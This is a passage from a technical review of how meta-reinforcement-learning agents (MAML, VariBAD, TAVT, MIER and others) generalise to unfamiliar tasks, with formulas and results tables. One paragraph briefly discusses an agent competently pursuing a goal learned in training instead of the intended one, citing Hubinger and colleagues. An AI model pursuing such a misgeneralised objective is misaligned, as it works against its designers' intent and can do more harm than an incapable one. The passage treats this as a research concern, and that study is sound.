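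$$c = \frac{R_{\text{adapted}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

R_untrained is the return of a network with random weights, and R_scratch is the return of the same network after training on the test task alone. A score of 1 means the meta-trained agent eventually did as well as one trained from scratch, and 0 means it did no better than an untrained network. The table shows average scores over all pairs in which the training and test tasks differ.

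| Agent | Navigation | Sparse navigation | Speed | Speed to direction | Cheetah and ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², gradient updates | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, gradient updates | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

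With fixed weights, RL² and VariBAD only partly solved the speed tasks, even when the new range was close to the training range, and their scores averaged about zero across all the shifts. Gradient updates raised both agents' scores on every kind of transfer, and VariBAD then matched MAML on the speed tasks.

The scores measure an agent's final performance, not how quickly it learns. On the speed tasks, agents that updated their weights generally learned faster than an agent trained from scratch when the new range was closer to the old one than to zero. For example, training on speeds from 1 to 2 helped with speeds from 2 to 3, but training on running backwards at 1 to 2 was a poor start for running forwards at 0 to 1. On the navigation tasks, RL² and VariBAD usually took longer to learn with gradient updates than an agent trained from scratch, so meta-training had slowed them down.

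The exploration fault is clearest in sparse navigation. VariBAD agents trained on goals to the left followed a fixed path to the left when the goal was on the right, so they never received a reward. MAML also earned no reward on any attempt, so its gradients stayed at zero throughout adaptation and it scored 0.00, despite being nominally consistent. VariBAD did better with gradient updates, apparently because updating its encoder and its estimates of future reward changed its behaviour at random, which sometimes took it in the right direction.

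Xiong and colleagues also continued meta-training the agents on many tasks from the new distribution, then tested them on other tasks from it. VariBAD scored between 0.66 and 1.06 across the five kinds of transfer, relative to an agent meta-trained from scratch on the new distribution. MAML still failed on sparse navigation, scoring −0.02.

The gradient updates used 2 to 10 million steps of experience per task, whereas the agents with fixed weights had only a few episodes. The results show that further training can overcome most of the failures, but they don't show that a robot could recover quickly. Each result comes from three training runs and uses the best point on a smoothed learning curve, which favours agents whose scores fluctuate. Because gradient updates change the encoder and the policy together, the improvement doesn't show which fault caused the failure, except on sparse navigation.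 The updates temporarily made VariBAD worse on some familiar tasks, so it would help to know whether a task is unfamiliar before updating the weights.

### What do theoretical bounds predict?

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derives an upper limit on the loss between training and test tasks. The analysis, which first appeared in October 2025, assumes a finite set of states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and training tasks drawn independently from one distribution. For n training tasks, it gives

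$$\mathbb{E}\left[ J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{test}} \right] \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \left( \sqrt{2D} + \sqrt{\frac{2\, I(\theta; M_{1:n})}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \sum_{i} I(\phi_i; M_i \mid \theta)}{n}} \right)$$

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the training distribution differs from the test distribution. The next term depends on how much information the meta-trained weights θ contain about the training tasks, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The last term depends on how much information each adapted policy φ_i contains about its task M_i. It remains even with infinitely many training tasks, because adapting to a task always requires some information about it. The factor 1/(1−γ) loosens the limit when later rewards count for more.

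Liu also shows that D is at most the sum of separate contributions from changes in the starting state, the physics and the rewards. In principle, researchers can use this to attribute a shift to one of these three sources.

The limit is too loose to predict the losses in the earlier experiments. With rewards between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than 1/(1−γ), and the first term alone reaches that value when D is 0.5. If target speeds follow a bell curve, moving the curve by one standard deviation raises D to 0.5. D is infinite if the training range ends at 1.5 and the test range starts at 2.5.

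D can also be infinite when the test tasks are a small subset of the training tasks, even though such tests should be easier. For that case, Liu derives another limit, which can loosen when designers add training tasks unrelated to the test. This is compatible with MAML's failure to improve on Meta-World when the number of training families rose from 10 to 45. But those test families were not a subset of the training families, and a looser limit doesn't mean the agent will do worse.

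### A low return can hide a capable agent

RL² and VariBAD scored below zero on ordinary navigation, which means that with fixed weights they did worse than untrained networks. A plausible reason is that they could still navigate but went to the wrong place. The goal lies on the edge of a circle of radius 1, and the penalty is the agent's distance from it. An agent that stays at the centre therefore gets a penalty of 1, while one that moves to the opposite edge gets a penalty of 2.

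Researchers cannot tell from a low return alone whether an agent has become incapable or is competently pursuing a goal from its training. They can check by also scoring its behaviour against the training goals. If VariBAD reliably reaches the places where goals were during training, it has kept its skill at navigation. The difference matters for the concern Hubinger and colleagues raised about learned objectives, because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than an incapable one.

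The agent might still be walking left out of habit rather than to reach a goal. Starting it to the left of its old goals would help distinguish the two, since it would keep walking left out of habit but turn back to reach a goal. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) proposes a general version of this test for transformers that learn from their own interactions. The method is to list candidate strategies, search for histories after which they would choose different actions, and compare the model's choices with those of each strategy. This identifies the closest strategy on the list, though the model may reach the same choices by a different internal method.

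## What reduces the loss, and at what cost?

Researchers have tried to reduce the loss by continuing to train the agent on the new task, generating extra training tasks, concentrating training on the hardest tasks, and changing the agent's network. Most of these methods beat standard agents on unfamiliar tasks in their developers' own tests, but results from other groups are less encouraging. In *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) reran two of the earlier methods on robot-arm tasks. On average, neither did noticeably better than an older agent it had beaten in its developers' tests.

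### Continuing to train on the new task

MQL and MIER, two of the agents in the running-speed tests, both update the policy's weights during meta-testing. One episode provides only 200 steps of experience, far too few to train a policy by ordinary means, so they reuse experience stored during meta-training. That experience comes from other tasks, and the two methods make it usable in different ways.

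**MQL reweights old experience.** In the method of Fakoor and colleagues, the agent

1. runs for 200 steps on the new task;
2. makes a few gradient updates to its policy using only those steps (five per episode in the running-speed task);
3. fits a simple classifier to tell the new transitions from a sample of 200 to 400 old ones, which gives each old transition the odds β that it came from the new task;
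4. makes many more updates (400 per episode) on old transitions, which count in proportion to β.

A penalty keeps the weights θ close to their meta-trained values. Together, the steps aim to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell(\theta)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\beta\, \ell(\theta)] - (1 - \text{ESS})\, \|\theta - \theta_{\text{meta}}\|^2, \qquad \text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \beta_k\right)^2}{m \sum_k \beta_k^2}$$

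where ℓ is the reinforcement-learning objective for the new task and m is the number of transitions in the sample. ESS, the effective sample size, is close to 1 when the old and new experience are alike and close to 0 when they are not.

MQL therefore relies less on old experience and penalizes changes to the weights more heavily as the task becomes less familiar. In the Hard speed test, where the shift was largest, β was close to 0 for much of training and the penalty was near its maximum. Reweighting, the most distinctive part of the method, thus contributed little, and MQL's lead over the recurrent version of TD3 must have come mainly from the few updates on new data.

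Mendonca and colleagues explain that reweighting works only if the old transitions could also have occurred in the new task. With a target speed of 2.75, a cheetah running at speed 1 receives a reward of −1.75. It never received that reward at that speed in the Hard test's training tasks, so the correct weight for its old transitions at speed 1 is zero.

**MIER relabels old experience.** During meta-training, MIER fits a model that predicts the reward and next state from the current state, the action and a context φ. It trains the model so that a few gradient steps on the context alone are enough to fit a familiar task:

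$$\phi' = \phi - \alpha \nabla_{\phi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[ -\log p(s', r \mid s, a;\, \theta, \phi) \right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and α is the step size. At meta-testing, the agent

1. collects 200 steps on the new task in the speed tests, or 400 in the tests of direction and reversed joints;
2. adjusts the context with 10 or 20 gradient steps;
3. adjusts the whole model with another 100 steps, in the speed tests only;
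4. checks the model on the fifth of the new data that it held back, and continues only if the prediction error is low enough;
5. replaces the rewards in its stored experience with the model's predictions for the new task;
6. trains the policy on the relabelled experience, with a small share of real data from the new task.

The old transition at speed 1 now has a reward of about −1.75 and is useful. If the physics has changed, MIER also chooses new actions with its current policy and predicts the next states. Because the model predicts only one step from a real stored state, its errors do not build up as they would over a whole simulated episode.

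However, relabelling cannot supply states the robot never reached. If the cheetah seldom ran faster than 1.5 during meta-training, its stored experience contains few examples of running at 2.75, so the model and the policy still have to extrapolate.

Both methods need the stored experience at meta-testing, and MQL's took up to 3 gigabytes. Peng and colleagues note that this grows with the number of training tasks, although Fakoor and colleagues suggest keeping only the most useful transitions. Peng and colleagues also report that meta-testing took more than 500 seconds for MIER, but it is unclear whether that was for one task or all 30 in their test set. Even if it was for all 30, MIER needs about 17 seconds per task, which is too slow for a robot that has to adjust before it falls.

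If the policy's weights are updated on the new task, a good score may come from ordinary learning, so the experiment no longer tests the agent's learned adaptation alone. On the ant with reversed joints, for example, MIER's lead over PEARL came from this further training. MIER's updates are still modest compared with those in the study by Xiong and colleagues, which used millions of steps from each new task.

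### Inventing extra training tasks

The alternative is to prepare the agent during meta-training and keep its weights fixed afterwards. Lee and Chung's method, latent dynamics mixture (LDM), does this with imaginary tasks, as they describe in *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture*. They run 16 copies of the agent in parallel. Fourteen practise real training tasks, and a VariBAD-style encoder estimates a context for each. The other two practise invented tasks, whose contexts are weighted sums of the fourteen real ones:

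$$\hat{m} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i m_i, \qquad \alpha \sim \beta \cdot \text{Dirichlet}(1, \dots, 1) - \frac{\beta - 1}{n}$$

The Dirichlet distribution draws random positive weights that add up to 1. (This β is unrelated to the one in MQL.) A decoder turns the mixed context into rewards, which replace the real ones. For example, mixing running east with running north could produce running north-east.

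With β = 1, every weight lies between 0 and 1, so the invented tasks lie between real ones. A larger β allows negative weights and weights above 1, which can produce tasks beyond the training range. Lee and Chung tried five values of β, and 1 worked best in most of their experiments, so the tasks LDM invented were mainly between the real ones.

The decoder can also undermine the method. On a grid with 18 training goals and 27 test goals, it learned that only the 18 training cells ever gave a reward, so it predicted zero everywhere else, whatever the context. Lee and Chung randomly blanked out the decoder's state and action inputs so that it had to rely on the context. LDM then scored higher than standard agents, including RL² and VariBAD, on unseen goals in the grid and on simulated robots. LDM's invented tasks vary only in their rewards, so they do not prepare an agent for new physics.

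### Task-Aware Virtual Training

Kim and colleagues found that the context an encoder inferred from invented experience of this kind was often far from the mixture used to generate it. Their agent, TAVT, builds on PEARL and changes the training in several ways.

**Spacing the contexts.** TAVT trains its encoder so that the distance between two contexts matches a measure of how much the tasks differ:

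$$d(M_i, M_j) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[\, |R_i(s,a) - R_j(s,a)| + \eta\, W_2\big(P_i(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P_j(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \right]$$

R is a task's reward rule, P is its physics, W₂ measures the distance between two probability distributions, and η sets how much weight the physics gets. When tasks differ in target running speed, this orders the contexts by speed, so a mixture of two contexts is more likely to correspond to a speed between theirs.

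The decoder invents experience by generating both rewards and next states. To make this experience consistent, one training loss requires the encoder to recover the mixed context from it. Another loss pushes the decoder towards realistic output by using a discriminator, a network trained to tell invented experience from real experience.

During meta-testing, TAVT keeps its weights fixed. It first explores, usually for two episodes, by acting on a series of mixed contexts and switching to a new one every 20 or 50 steps. It then infers the task, and only the next episode counts toward its score.

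Errors in the predicted next states made the agent overestimate future rewards. For robots with varying mass, Kim and colleagues therefore blended 10% predicted next state with 90% real next state from a training task. This mix gave the best results, but it also means the invented robots moved almost exactly like the training robots.

Most of the test tasks lie between the training tasks. The cheetah trained on target speeds below 0.5 and between 3 and 3.5, and the test targets ran from 0.75 to 2.75. The hopper and walker had the same ranges for the factor that multiplied their body mass. An ant trained on goals less than 1 or at least 2.5 from its start had to reach goals at 1.75, and another trained on four directions had to run along the diagonals between them. On the cheetah, the walker and the ant with goals, TAVT performed nearly as well as a version that had also trained on the test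 tasks. LDM did badly on the robots with varying mass, as expected given that its tasks vary only in reward.

Kim and colleagues also used two Meta-World families, reaching a point and pushing an object to a point. They divided the box of possible goals into 125 cells. In the "gap" tests, agents trained on the outer cells and were tested on the central 27. The "beyond" tests did the reverse. The table gives success rates over five training runs, and its last column averages the four tests on unfamiliar goals. CCM is a version of PEARL that trains its encoder to keep contexts from different tasks apart.

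| Agent | Reach, whole box | Reach, gap | Reach, beyond | Push, whole box | Push, gap | Push, beyond | Average, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 97% | 56% | 48% | 94% | 78% | 55% | 59% |
| RL² | 95% | 86% | 73% | 98% | 79% | 38% | 69% |
| VariBAD | 73% | 82% | 82% | 88% | 83% | 65% | 78% |
| LDM | 76% | 87% | 79% | 83% | 77% | 72% | 79% |
| PEARL | 48% | 52% | 48% | 61% | 79% | 55% | 59% |
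| CCM | 65% | 78% | 81% | 18% | 12% | 15% | 47% |
| AMAGO | 71% | 93% | 43% | 87% | 98% | 83% | 79% |
| MIER | 61% | 62% | 65% | 59% | 45% | 61% | 58% |
| TAVT | 98% | 96% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 92% | 96% |

RL² had the largest drop, from 98% to 38% on pushing, although the two figures come from separately trained agents. LDM's average was within a point of VariBAD's, and MIER's was within a point of PEARL's. Differences this small mean little, because scores for the same agent often varied by 10 points or more between training runs. Kim and colleagues ran LDM and MIER from public code with default settings. MIER's developers had chosen its defaults for robots that run, so settings chosen for these tasks might have improved its scores.

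Only part of TAVT's large lead is specific to unfamiliar goals. When trained on the whole box, TAVT scored 98% and PEARL scored 48% and 61%, so TAVT is also much better on familiar tasks. Comparing TAVT with a version that lacks invented tasks gives a fairer estimate of what those tasks add. That version had clearly lower returns on the cheetah's new speeds and the walker's new masses, which both fall in gaps within the training range.

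The "beyond" tests also go only slightly beyond the training region. For reaching, the box measures 20 by 10 by 25 centimetres, and the test goals are the centres of the outer cells, at most about 3.4 centimetres outside the training region. If success means getting within 5 centimetres, a common criterion in Meta-World, an arm that stopped at the edge of its training region would succeed every time. For pushing, the largest distance is about 2.2 centimetres. TAVT's scores of 99% and 92% are therefore weak evidence of extrapolation, and the agents that scored below 50% must have had some problem other than extrapolation.

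A third test of extrapolation suits TAVT unusually well. The ant trained on directions of 0° and 90° and then had to run at −45°, 45° and 135°. TAVT mixes contexts with β = 2, which for two tasks gives weights from −0.5 to 1.5. If the context varies evenly with the angle, the mixed contexts correspond to directions from −45° to 135°, and the two hardest test directions lie exactly at the ends of that range. By the same reasoning, a mixture of three training speeds in the Hard speed test of Fakoor and colleagues could produce a target of at most 2.5, where the test range begins. Raising β to 3 would extend the reach, but 2 worked best in the three environments where Kim and colleagues compared values.

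Those three environments were also among the test environments, so the choice of β gave TAVT an advantage over its rivals, which ran on default settings. TAVT's developers chose all the splits and ran all the agents. Najar and colleagues tested METTA on new Meta-World families in their 2026 comparison, but the only methods from this section they included were plain baselines such as PEARL and VariBAD.

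TAVT's extra demands come mostly during training, when it needs several more networks, more memory and more settings to tune than PEARL. Kim and colleagues describe the extra training time as slight and report that the other agents did not catch up when they trained for longer.

### Practising the hardest tasks

The standard objective averages performance across training tasks, so an agent can do well on it while failing on a few difficult tasks, often at the edge of the training range. For example, an ant trained with PEARL on a square of target velocities did worst on the fastest ones.

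Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the training process search for difficult tasks. Their agent, AdMRL, learns a model of the physics, which all its tasks share, and trains a policy for each task by practising inside that model. With φ for the model's weights and ψ for the numbers that define a task, it solves

$$\min_{\phi} \max_{\psi} \left[\, J^*(\psi) - J(\phi, \psi) \right]$$

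where J\* is the best possible return on the task and J is the return of the policy trained inside the model. After working on one task, AdMRL calculates how this shortfall would change with ψ and moves the task in the direction that makes the shortfall larger. It then collects real experience on the harder task and corrects its model.

In the test outside the training distribution, an ant had to match a target velocity with two components. Training targets came from the square between −3 and 3, and test targets lay on the edge of the square between −5 and 5. Every test target was therefore faster than any training target, with a speed of at least 5 compared with at most about 4.2. AdMRL came much closer to the best possible return than two otherwise identical agents whose training tasks were drawn from a uniform distribution or a bell curve. Its model of the physics was also more accurate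 on the new tasks. A likely reason is that AdMRL's search soon moves to the edge of the training range, where the ant has to run fast, while random sampling seldom picks tasks there.

This is good evidence that the choice of training tasks matters, because all three agents trained on the same number of tasks. It is weaker evidence about meta-reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because AdMRL receives the reward rule for each test task and so has no hidden goal to infer, and because Lin, Thomas and colleagues left PEARL and MAML out of this test. AdMRL also requires designers to write the rewards as a smooth function of a few known numbers. It needs little real experience, at most 0.8 million training steps compared with 2.5 million for PEARL and 80 million for MAML, but it has to train for a long time inside the model to achieve this.

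Searching for the single worst task can be too extreme, since some tasks are hopeless for any agent. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, instead maximise the average return over the worst share α of tasks:

$$J_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[ V_M \mid V_M \le q_\alpha \right]$$

V_M is the agent's expected return on task M, and q_α is the return that a share α of tasks fall below. Suppose one agent scores 90 on nine tasks and 0 on a tenth, while another scores 75 on all ten. The first has the higher average, 81 against 75, but with α = 0.1 the objective is 0 for the first and 75 for the second.

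One way to improve an agent's returns on its worst tasks is to train only on the lowest-scoring tasks in each batch, but this discards most of the data, and an agent trained this way on simulated robots did not learn at all. RoML, the method Greenberg and colleagues recommend, keeps all the data and trains on low-scoring tasks more often. It consistently improved the worst returns, and it improved the average return in some experiments. Designers can add it to an existing agent such as VariBAD if they can choose which training tasks to run.

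RoML was built for hard tasks inside the training distribution, so its results are not evidence about tasks outside it. Its objective, J_α, ignores tasks with probability zero, as the ordinary objective does. EPOpt-PPO, which trained on its worst episodes, extrapolated better than plain PPO to altered physics, which is some indirect evidence that focusing on hard tasks also helps outside the training distribution. RoML probably lowers returns on easy tasks.

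How much caution is worthwhile depends on how different the new tasks will be, which designers rarely know. DiAMetR, the agent in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022), has several policies suited to different amounts of shift. It waits until meta-testing to choose between them, trying them out and increasingly favouring those that do well. It beat RL², VariBAD and another agent, HyperX, on shifted tasks, and by more as the shift grew. It matched or beat them on the training distribution, so the extra robustness did not visibly reduce performance there.

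During meta-testing, DiAMetR needs up to 250 trials on tasks from the new distribution to choose a policy, after which it can solve each further task within one trial. The other agents were also fine-tuned on 250 trials, so the comparison was fair in this respect. Because the procedure adapts to a new distribution of tasks, it is of little use to a robot that faces a single unfamiliar task.

### Predicting part of the policy's weights

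FLAP, the agent of Peng and colleagues, adapts without gradient steps or stored experience. All tasks share the early layers of its policy, and each training task has its own last layer. In simplified form, the action in state s on task i is

$$a = w_i^{\top} \phi(s) + b_i$$

where φ stands for the shared layers. The adapter, which predicts w_i and b_i from the latest transition, is a hypernetwork, meaning a network that outputs weights for another network. At meta-testing, the adapter replaces the last layer after every step for a fixed number of steps, and the agent then keeps the final version.

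To find out which part of the design helps, Peng and colleagues removed the adapter on the cheetah and trained the last layer on the new task by ordinary reinforcement learning. The return ended up about the same, but adaptation took at least 30 times as long. They concluded that the shared layers provide the generalisation and the adapter makes adaptation faster. A policy with a more complex task-specific part did no better.

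FLAP adapted up to eight times faster than earlier agents. It did worse than the full version of MIER on the ant with reversed joints, where MIER's extra training on relabelled experience seems to have been worthwhile. FLAP also relies on its shared layers already containing everything a good policy needs, which may not hold for very different tasks. If running at 2.75 requires a movement that no training task required, there may be no last layer that can produce it. When rewards are rare, a single transition often carries no information about the task, and FLAP's results were somewhat worse and more variable until the adapter received a sequence of transitions.

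### Would more training tasks be enough?

Designers can add training tasks by drawing more from the same range or by widening the range. The evidence for widening is stronger. OpenAI's robot hand performed far better in the real world after training on wider ranges of physics. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, VariBAD did well on most of the simulated-robot tests when it had also trained on the test tasks, so its network could handle them, but those tasks were then no longer outside the training distribution. Widening the range works best when designers can predict which tasks the agent will meet.

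Training on more tasks has had mixed results. AdA benefited from a larger pool of tasks, but MAML gained nothing from extra Meta-World task families, and the Alchemy agents hardly learned to adapt despite very varied training. MAML and the Alchemy agents had learned even their training tasks poorly, so more tasks may help only an agent that can already learn its current tasks.

Training on a broader range of tasks makes learning harder, as happened with multi-task SAC on Meta-World. AdA learned from a broad range of tasks, but it used a large transformer, a curriculum and weeks of training.
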